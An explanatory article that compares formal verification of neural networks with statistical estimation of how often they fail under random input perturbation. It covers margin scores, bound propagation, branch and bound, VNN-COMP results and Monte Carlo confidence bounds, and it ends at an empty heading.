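# Estimating how often neural networks fail under perturbation, instead of proving that they never do

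## Failures under perturbation and the two questions asked about them

A neural network is robust to the extent that its output stays correct when its input changes slightly. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) gives the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads as a speed limit sign.

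Researchers can test a network for such failures in two ways. They can try to determine whether any change of a permitted size makes it fail, or they can draw changes at random from a stated distribution and estimate how often it fails. A network can do very badly on the first test and very well on the second.

### The score, the input model and the failure probability

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a number called a logit for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. If the logits for a photograph are 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck", the network predicts "cat", with a lead of 1.5 over "dog".

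A perturbation δ changes the network's input from x to x + δ. The assessor also fixes an allowed region, normally all inputs within some distance ε of the original. Distance may mean the largest change to any single pixel value or the straight-line length of the whole change. The choice matters because a change of 0.03 to each of 3,072 pixel values has size 0.03 by the first measure and about 1.7 by the second. An adversarial example is a perturbed input inside the allowed region on which the network fails.

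It helps to have a single number that tells whether the network has failed. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the margin by which the best rival class beats the original one. Write c for the class that the network assigns to the unperturbed input and z_i(x) for the logit of class i. The score is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [z_i(x) − z_c(x)],

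and the network fails exactly when s(x) ≥ 0. For the photograph above, s is −1.5. A perturbation that lowers "cat" to 3.4 and raises "dog" to 3.6 brings s to 0.2, which is a failure. A tie, s = 0, counts as a failure by convention. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still works with this margin, measured from the true class. Nothing ties s to image classes, however. Webb and colleagues also discuss a network that gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, with ten safety properties, and for each property one can write a score that reaches zero exactly when the advice violates it.

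The remaining ingredient is the input model, the probability distribution from which one draws inputs when counting failures. If X is a random draw from it, the failure probability is

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0).

When the input model is uniform over the allowed region, p is the fraction of the region's volume on which the network fails. One minus p is the average-case robustness, which some papers call probabilistic robustness. Because p is defined with respect to the input model, changing the input model can change p even if the network stays the same.

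### Whether p is above zero, and how large it is

Verification tries to determine, by analysing the network itself, whether s reaches zero anywhere in the allowed region. With some exceptions discussed below, this is the same as asking whether p is above zero. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every sound and complete tool, one that never errs and eventually reaches an answer, returns either SAT or UNSAT. These terms come from logic and are easy to read backwards. SAT means that a violating input exists, and UNSAT means that none does. Reaching an answer takes a lot of computation for large networks.

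Estimation starts from the same score and is used to find how large p is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) states this problem in the verifiers' terms. Its "violation rate" is the share of inputs that violate the property, out of all inputs that meet the stated constraints, and it equals p under a uniform input model.

Measuring how often a network fails near an input can reveal differences that a verifier misses. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compare two correctly classified inputs. The network correctly classifies 99% of the local region around point A, but only 1% of the region around point B. A verifier returns the same answer for both because each has at least one failure nearby, even though almost any random perturbation of B changes the prediction.

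An attack is a directed search for a failing input. It can prove that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but if it runs out of steps, one may still exist. As Mu and Lim point out, the share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the share that have no adversarial example.

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) treat how easy a network is to attack as a separate question from whether a robustness property holds and how often an average user would encounter a violation. They tested small networks that classify images of clothing and traffic signs. For networks with ordinary training, their verifier could confirm the robustness properties on at most 1.5% of images. Random sampling around the images gave scores of 100% and over 98% on two of those properties, which they set aside as deceptively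 high. That criticism is fair if the scores are used as a substitute for verification, but they may still be accurate estimates of how often a random perturbation causes a violation.

### When a failure probability of zero means that no failure exists

Webb and colleagues write that p = 0 corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network. This holds under fairly common conditions. Suppose some allowed input x* is strictly misclassified, so that s(x*) > 0. The usual network layers compute continuous functions, so s is also continuous and stays above zero throughout some small ball around x*. The part of that ball inside the allowed region has positive volume, even if x* lies on the region's edge. If the input model gives positive probability to every part of the region with positive volume, then p > 0. Conversely, if p > 0 and the input model draws only from the allowed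 region, then that region contains at least one failing input.

Ties, where s = 0, are a harmless exception. A decision boundary may touch the allowed region at a single point, so that s is zero there and negative everywhere else. The network fails at that point by the convention above, but p is still zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that a distribution with a density gives probability zero to any single point, line or other thin set.

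A more serious gap arises when the input model covers only a thin set of inputs. Suppose a tester brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount and does nothing else. The resulting images form a line through a space with thousands of dimensions. If the network never fails on that line, p is zero, even if the network fails on much of the surrounding region and adversarial examples are plentiful. In their discussion, Webb and colleagues acknowledge the general possibility that counterexamples lie on a set of measure zero under the input distribution.

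*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for a network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The worst case is the supremum, the smallest number that the loss never exceeds under any allowed perturbation. The essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss exceeds only with probability zero. It can be lower than the supremum, so an adversary limited to it is weaker. Robey and colleagues add, however, that for rich enough classes of models, training against either can reach the same optimal value.

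Gaussian noise causes the opposite problem. It has no maximum size, so every region of positive volume has some probability, however far it is from the original input. This makes p greater than zero for practically any classifier that ever changes its prediction, even if there is no failure within ε. Han and colleagues therefore state the link between average-case and adversarial robustness for noise restricted to a ball.

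Pixel values in a digital image are discrete, so there are finitely many allowed inputs, and a uniform input model gives each one a positive probability. The two questions therefore coincide completely, including for ties. This is of little practical help, though. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of a single handwritten-digit image at over 10^200. If only one of them fails, p is positive but far too small for random sampling to find the failure in practice.

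### One input, a whole dataset, and a threshold

The quantity p describes one input and its surroundings, so a test set yields thousands of values. Researchers summarize them either by averaging p over the dataset or by reporting the share of inputs whose p is at or below a chosen threshold ρ. Mu and Lim use the complement of the average, which they call "tower robustness". It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a randomly perturbed version of a randomly drawn input. The threshold version is the "ProbAcc" measure of Robey and colleagues.

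*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for training methods, reports results on both questions for a ResNet-18, a common image network. The network had ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy is 94.85% on unperturbed images and 0% under a strong attack. Under uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, its average-case robustness is 97.64%, so the average p is 2.36%, and p is at most 1% for 89.82% of the images.

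The failures are spread very unevenly across the images. Zhang and colleagues also report that p is at most 0.05 for 93.48% of the images and at most 0.1 for 95.04%. Even if every image with p up to 0.1 had the highest p these figures permit, the remaining images, about one in twenty, would still account for nearly half of the average failure probability. Users whose photographs resemble those images would find the network much less reliable than they would expect from the 97.64% figure.

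The share of images with p at or below a threshold doesn't determine the average p either. Suppose we know only that 89.82% of images have p at most 0.01. The average p could be as low as about 0.1% if those images never fail and the rest barely exceed the threshold, or as high as about 11% if those images are exactly at the threshold and the rest always fail. Mu and Lim derive bounds of this kind. The lower bound comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average. The threshold can also be set at very different values. Webb and colleagues set theirs at e^−250, or roughly 10^−109, in a test on 50 handwritten digits.

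If a network misclassifies an input and gives the same wrong answer under every perturbation, p is 0 when the score compares outputs with the network's own prediction, as in Webb and colleagues' formula, and 1 when it compares them with the true class. Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own output, at least in training, because this keeps accuracy and robustness separate. Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified inputs out of both summaries because they don't consider being "robustly wrong" meaningful robustness, and they report that Robey and colleagues' published code included such inputs.

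Counting the misclassified 5.15% of images as failures would lower the 89.82% above to about 85.2%, a difference large enough to make a comparison between papers misleading. Zhang and colleagues do, however, count all test images when they compute accuracy under attack, so the two kinds of figure have different denominators even within their benchmark.

### A linear classifier on 3,072 pixel values

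A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose decision boundary is a flat surface, and an input at a straight-line distance of 0.5 from that boundary. The input model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every pixel value. (Some values will leave the range from 0 to 1, which the example ignores.)

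Han and colleagues note that such noise has a length close to σ√d in d dimensions. Here that is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the typical perturbation is eleven times as long as the distance to the boundary. One might expect it to cross the boundary about half the time.

It almost never does, because only movement at right angles to the boundary changes the score. Let u be the direction of length one that points straight at the boundary, and scale s so that it measures distance. Then

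s(x + δ) = −0.5 + u·δ,

where u·δ is the sum of the pixel changes δ_j, each weighted by the matching component u_j. The variance of this sum is σ² times the sum of the squared u_j, and the squares add up to one because u has length one. So u·δ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels there are. The network fails when this quantity reaches 0.5, five standard deviations out, and the probability of that is

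p = Φ(−0.5/0.1) = Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10^−7,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. That is about 3 failures in 10 million draws. The average-case robustness is Φ(5), in agreement with the formula that Han and colleagues give for a linear classifier with two classes.

An attacker who knows u can cross the boundary with a step of just over 0.5 in that direction, which is less than a tenth as long as the typical noise. If the components of u are all of similar size, this step changes each pixel value by about 0.009. More noise makes random failures more common but doesn't change the step the attacker needs. At σ = 0.25, p is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%.

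A verifier's answer depends on the radius of the allowed region. No failure exists within a ball of radius 0.4 around the input. A ball of radius 0.6 extends past the boundary, which is 0.5 away, so the verifier correctly returns SAT. If inputs are drawn uniformly from this larger ball instead of with Gaussian noise, the failure probability p is the fraction of the ball's volume that lies past the boundary. This failing slice fits inside a ball of radius √(0.6² − 0.5²), about 0.33, and the ratio of the two balls' volumes is roughly (0.33/0.6)^3,072. So p is above zero but below 10^−790.

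## The case for proving that no failure exists, and what the proof costs

The linear classifier above fails on about 3 in 10 million noisy inputs, but an attacker who knows where its boundary lies can make it fail every time. Because the attacker chooses the input, the failure rate under random noise doesn't limit how often the attacker succeeds. A proof that the allowed region contains no failing input guarantees that any attack confined to that region will fail.

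A proof that the network never fails in a region also guarantees that the failure probability p is zero for every distribution of inputs within that region. An estimate of p applies only to the distribution it was made for, so a new camera or different lighting may make it useless.

In some systems, a single failing input invalidates the safety argument. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems about networks that certify the safety of a controller. One property to prove is forward invariance, which means that a system inside the safe set is still inside it one step later. If this holds for every state in the set, the system never leaves. A small failure probability gives little assurance, because each state follows from the one before and the system may keep returning to a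 state where the property fails.

However, the guarantee covers only one region and one property. A proof about pixel changes of up to 0.03 in one photograph doesn't extend to rotations of that photograph or to other photographs.

### Exact search over the states of the units

Verification research has concentrated on networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, usually with a constant added. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a linear function of its input. The inputs that produce those states form a region with flat sides, and linear programming can quickly find the highest score s in that region.

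Repeating this for every pattern of states would settle whether s ever reaches zero, but n units have up to 2^n patterns. Each network in ACAS Xu, a much-studied set of networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions, has 300 units and therefore up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids going through the patterns one by one. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables, lets them violate the ReLU rule temporarily, and repairs violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs of the same unit fail. The original running times on ACAS Xu still ranged from seconds to days, and some runs didn't finish.

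Another exact method gives the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values. Suppose we know that a unit's z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Write h for its output and a for a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

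The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Commercial solvers can handle many such programs in reasonable time, according to *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025). Tight bounds l and u help a great deal, because they can show that a unit's z never changes sign, and such a unit needs no variable a.

### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

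Interval bound propagation needs the least computation to get l and u. It starts from the range of each input and computes the range of each unit from the ranges in the layer before, as if those values could vary independently. They usually can't, so the computed ranges are wider than the true ones.

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units in each layer. In the first layer, both units output x. In every later layer, the units compute ReLU(2a − b) and ReLU(2b − a), where a and b are the outputs of the previous layer. Since a and b are always equal, every unit outputs x, which never exceeds 1.

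Interval propagation ignores that a and b are equal. After the first layer, both have the range [0, 1], which is exact. In the second layer, the computed range of 2a − b runs from 2·0 − 1 = −1 to 2·1 − 0 = 2, and the ReLU cuts this to [0, 2]. In the third layer, it runs from −2 to 4, which the ReLU cuts to [0, 4]. The upper bound doubles with each layer and reaches 512 in the tenth, while the true maximum stays at 1. If a failure means that an output reaches 3, interval propagation can prove the two-layer network safe but not the three-layer one.

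Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each unit with linear functions of earlier values instead of constants. In this example, it would write 2a − b as 2x − x = x and recover the exact range. Unstable units, whose z can be positive or negative, are harder to bound because a ReLU isn't linear across zero. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, bounds the output of an unstable unit between two straight lines, u(z − l)/(u − l) above and αz below, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

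Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small network on which to compare the methods. Its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

g₁ = ReLU(4h₁ − 2h₂), g₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂),

y = −2g₁ + g₂.

Interval bounds place y between −56 and 32. The exact range, which Marzari and colleagues computed with a mixed-integer program, is about −33 to 18.9. Suppose we want to prove that y stays above −35. This is true, but the interval bound of −56 is too low to prove it. Linear bounds with α = 0 raise the lower limit to −42. If the bounds on the hidden units stay the same, the best choice of α, about 0.08, raises it to −40.7, which is still too low to prove that y stays above −35.

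### Branch and bound

When bounds are too loose to settle whether the network is safe, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part. It can split the input region, or it can treat an unstable unit's on and off states as two cases. Each case has fewer unstable units and therefore tighter bounds. The search ends when the bounds prove every case safe or the verifier finds a counterexample.

For the network above, start by splitting on g₁. If it is off, y equals g₂, which is never negative, so this case is finished. If it is on, y simplifies to −6h₁ + 5h₂. Now split on h₂:

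- If h₂ is off, then 4x₂ ≤ 3x₁. Since x₁ is at most 2, x₂ is at most 1.5 and h₁ at most 5.5, so y is at least −33.
- If h₂ is on, split on h₁ as well. With h₁ off, y is at least 0. With h₁ on, y equals −27x₁ + 14x₂, and because 4x₂ ≥ 3x₁ this is again at least −33.

All four cases stay above −35, which completes the proof. The four hidden units have 16 patterns of states, so the search checked 4 cases instead of 16. The saving is usually far greater in large networks, but it is not guaranteed, and the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

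This combination is now the leading approach. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, chooses the slopes α by gradient ascent, builds the constraints from each split into the bounds, and runs on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant in the same competition, tries an attack and then linear bounds, with no branching. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so branching doesn't account for the whole difference.

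### What NP-hardness implies

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard by converting a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

A network can encode a 3-SAT formula by using one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one hidden unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause "A or not B or C", that unit is ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C). Two more units per variable compute min(A, 1 − A), which is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1, so values in between are ruled out. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs only c + 2v hidden units. A verifier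 that always finished in time polynomial in the size of the network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The result concerns the worst networks of each size. It doesn't show that a network trained on photographs is among them, or that any particular property takes long to prove. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the tools solved all of them within time limits averaging about 100 seconds.

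Neither the size of a network nor the function it computes determines how hard it is to verify. Another of the benchmarks uses a program that increases the number of unstable units in a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, runs every entrant on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later the competition had grown to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

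α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 93.8%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with an AI coding assistant, was close behind with 3,108. Nearly a third of all instances come from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, and without it α,β-CROWN's share drops to 90.9%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, from the smallest networks to the largest.

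| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80.0% of 200 |
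| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% of 18 |

With better tools and hardware, ACAS Xu verification problems that once took days or never finished can now all be solved within two minutes, and three different tools have solved the complete set.

The percentages for image classifiers don't measure how many ordinary photographs a tool could handle. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack found an adversarial example or simple linear bounds gave a proof, so only harder cases remain. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out the easy proofs. Some of the 18 properties for VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change, so the results on that network are weaker evidence of scale than its size suggests. The sentence classifiers are small because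 a separate language model first converts the sentences into lists of numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

The transformer networks are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best solved 61.5%. ACT's figure calls for caution because the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

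Wrong answers are a problem for the whole field, since the value of a proof depends on whether the program that produced it is correct. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds to finite precision, so its output may differ very slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that other programs can check.

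Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%) unresolved. The more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 correctly classified 85.37% of unperturbed images, compared with 94.85% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although the architectures differ.

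Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. That CIFAR-10 network has proofs for 60.28% of the test images and no verdict for another 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be from 60.28% to 74.61%. A narrower version has proofs for 66.04% and no verdict for 6.58%, so its share could be from 66.04% to 72.62%. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be more robust, even though the narrower one has more proofs.

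All of these networks are far smaller than the largest in use. Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

### Whether a verdict of "not robust" is worth having

Verification can be uninformative even when it is fast. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a strong attack succeeds on every image that the ResNet-18 classifies correctly, so even an instant verifier would return SAT for all of them. Marzari and colleagues object more generally that formal methods reject a whole region because of a single adversarial input, however isolated it is. Their remedy is to estimate the ranges of hidden units from samples, which tightens the bounds but makes them hold only with high probability.

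Defenders of verification can answer that the verdicts start to differ once developers train for the property they want to prove. Casadio and colleagues tested a property that limits how far a network's outputs may move when the input changes by at most ε. With ordinary training, their verifier proved it for 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs. After training that penalized large changes in output relative to the change in input, it proved the property for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs. The gains were smaller for the property most users care about, which is that the predicted class stays the same. The share of inputs for which the verifier proved that property rose from 1.5% to 34% for clothing and from 0.5% to 4.5% for traffic signs.

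Bosman and colleagues look for each input's critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which the network provably still gives the right class. This is more general than checking each input at one fixed ε, because an input that was only "not robust at 0.04" can now be reported as "robust up to 0.031". They call the distribution of these values over many inputs a robustness distribution, and it gives the share of inputs that are robust at any given ε.

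A verifier only determines whether the network is robust at a given ε, so they find the critical value by binary search. A network that is robust at one ε is also robust at every smaller one, so each result rules out part of the remaining range. They run several queries at once and cancel those that another result has made unnecessary. They searched a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002.

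The main experiment used 12 ordinarily trained networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those that each network classified correctly, which gave 2,301 pairs of a network and an image. They allowed one hour per query and found a critical ε for every pair. A timeout or a lack of memory left the value less certain than the grid allowed in only 61 cases.

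Which network looked more robust depended on the perturbation size ε. At ε = 0.012, a value common in earlier research, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Testing only at 0.012 would have favored the first network, even though its robustness falls much faster as perturbations grow.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distribution of the critical ε was compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images. They suggest that a network's robustness on unseen inputs could therefore be judged without verifying a large number of them. This would save considerable computation, but the evidence for relying on it is weak. A test on about 100 images can easily miss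 moderate departures from a log-normal shape, especially among the rare inputs with a very small critical ε, which matter most for safety. The pattern also did not hold consistently for networks with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

Individual images were less predictable than the overall distributions. If one network needed a large perturbation to fail on a training image, others tended to as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between networks. On test images the average was only 0.39. An image that is safe with one network may be fragile with another, even if the two networks have similar overall scores.

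A robustness distribution only partly resolves the complaint about uninformative verdicts. The critical ε measures how far away the nearest failure is, but not how much of the surrounding region fails. Two images can have the same critical ε even if slightly larger random noise almost never changes the prediction for one and nearly always changes it for the other. The distribution also reintroduces an assumption about inputs, because although each critical ε is proved, the share of inputs above a given value depends on which images the researchers drew.

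Verification also takes more computation this way, since each image now needs many queries. With two queries running at a time, verifying the digit networks took an average of about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time per image. Results for harder tasks were much less complete. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Bosman and colleagues got no answer at any ε for 30% of the test images they tried. The figure was 62% for the same architecture after one form of adversarial training. They left the network out of the rest of their analysis.

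## The case for measuring how often failures occur

Some of the networks above were judged "not robust" on every image, and others got no verdict. Whoever deploys such a network still has to decide whether it is safe enough. Webb and colleagues consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They argue that nobody is likely to train one that never errs, and that a network large enough to do the job well is probably too large to verify, even if it happens to be perfectly robust. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how robust the network is. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so showing that the failure probability p is below an agreed limit can be enough.

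*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) compares neural networks to jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers already calculate an engine's mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system. Failures that regulators class as "extremely improbable" may have a probability of at most 10^−9 per hour of operation.

The argument also assumes that inputs arise by chance. The pixel changes caused by a scratch on a camera lens, for example, aren't chosen to do the most damage. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, object that worst-case robustness around an input gives every nearby input the same importance, including those that practically never occur. They also consider it too weak, because it guarantees nothing about inputs that the tester didn't select. Requiring it around every possible input would be too strong, because that would rule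 out every useful classifier. One can turn any image into any other through a series of small steps, so if no step may change the class, all images must have the same class.

Mangal and colleagues propose a probabilistic requirement instead. Let D be the distribution of real inputs and f(x) the network's output, such as a list of class probabilities. For two inputs x and x′ drawn from D,

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − τ.

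In words, if two real inputs are within a distance r of each other, their outputs almost always differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. The tolerance τ is the share of such pairs that may violate this bound.

To check the property, their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to the combined network. It then works backwards from the outputs that violate the inequality, using abstract interpretation, a technique for approximating everything a program can do. This produces a set of flat-sided regions that together contain every violating pair. The regions also contain harmless pairs, so the algorithm samples from each region, discards pairs more than r apart and checks the rest. Because it samples where violations are common, it reweights the results to estimate the probability of violations under D, a method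 called importance sampling. The network passes if the estimated probabilities add up to at most τ. Mangal and colleagues had not finished implementing the algorithm and reported no experiments. Images would probably be difficult, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all pairs in a region are likely to be more than r apart, and the algorithm would discard almost every sample.

The failure probability can matter even for defence against attackers. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This defence works if the network is right on most of the copies. It therefore works better with a network that has one failure very close to the input but few overall than with a network whose nearest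 failure is farther away but which fails on most of the surrounding region. Outside such cases, Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against an effective adversary than how common failures are.

### Counting failures in random draws

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw M inputs from the input model, run the network on each and count the failures. Let I_m be 1 if the network fails on the m-th input and 0 otherwise. The Monte Carlo estimate is

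p̂ = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_M)/M.

Each I_m equals 1 with probability p, so its mean is p, and the mean of p̂ is p as well. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of I_m² is also p, which gives I_m a variance of p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by M divides its variance by M². Therefore

Var(p̂) = M·p(1 − p)/M² = p(1 − p)/M.

The standard error is the square root of this. For rare failures, the relative error is more useful, because an error of 0.001 is small if p is 0.1 and enormous if p is one in a million. Dividing the standard error by p gives

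√((1 − p)/(pM)) ≈ 1/√(pM) when p is small.

The product pM is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however many draws that takes. If p is one in a million, it takes about 100 million draws. For the linear classifier discussed earlier, with p ≈ 2.9 × 10^−7, it takes about 350 million.

### Confidence bounds and sample sizes

The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, and it can be misleading when the sample contains few failures. Confidence bounds avoid both problems. Write γ for the probability that we allow a bound to be wrong, so that γ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality says that, whatever the value of p,

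P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ gives M = ln(2/γ)/(2t²). For an error of at most t = 0.01 at 95% confidence, M is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 draws.

Because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, it is wasteful when failures are rare. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, which is binomial. If the tester sees k failures, the upper limit p_U is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability γ:

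Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(M, i)·p_U^i·(1 − p_U)^(M−i) = γ,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of M. For an interval with both an upper and a lower limit, one uses γ/2 at each end, and the lower limit is the p at which k or more failures would have probability γ/2. Suppose 3 out of 10,000 draws fail. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is about 0.0008, while a one-sided Hoeffding bound gives about 0.0125.

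With no failures at all, the sum has a single term, (1 − p_U)^M = γ, so

p_U = 1 − γ^(1/M) ≈ ln(1/γ)/M.

If M random draws produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is about 3/M. Showing that p is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million draws without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion.

Those 3 million draws are enough only if none of them fails, which is unlikely unless p is well below one in a million. If p is half that, the chance of at least one failure is about 78%. A single failure raises the upper limit on p to about 1.6 in a million. The tester can't keep drawing until the limit falls again, because the stated confidence holds only if the number of draws was fixed in advance.

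Showing that a network meets the aviation limit of 10^−9 per hour would take 3 billion failure-free draws, even if each draw represented a whole hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if any single misclassified picture could cause an accident, the limit per picture would have to be around 10^−14.

### Why the number of inputs and the size of the network don't matter

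None of these formulas contains the dimension of the input or the number of units in the network, because each draw gives a yes-or-no result and the distribution of the number of failures depends only on M and p. The dimension and the network can affect p, but two networks with the same p need the same number of draws. A tester who tried to cover the allowed region systematically would have to check 2^3,072 combinations even with only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

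The running time also depends on how long each draw takes. The table shows how long the three sample sizes above would take for a single input, at speeds calculated from the running times that Webb and colleagues and Baluta and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

| Network | Draws per second | 18,400 draws | 3 million draws | 100 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
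| Collision predictor with 6 inputs (Webb and colleagues) | 56 million | under 1 millisecond | 0.05 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Image classifiers with two layers of 256 units (Webb and colleagues) | 4.2 million | 4 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds | 24 seconds |
| DenseNet with 2 million parameters (Webb and colleagues) | 1,400 | 13 seconds | 36 minutes | 20 hours |
| ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units (Baluta and colleagues) | 330 | 55 seconds | 2.5 hours | 3.5 days |

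Even the fastest network can have failures too rare to find by random sampling. The collision predictor, which predicts whether two cars will collide, comes with 500 properties, of which 172 have counterexamples. Webb and colleagues drew 10 billion random inputs for each property and found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. Multilevel splitting, their method for rare events, found counterexamples for all 172.

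### What the bounds assume

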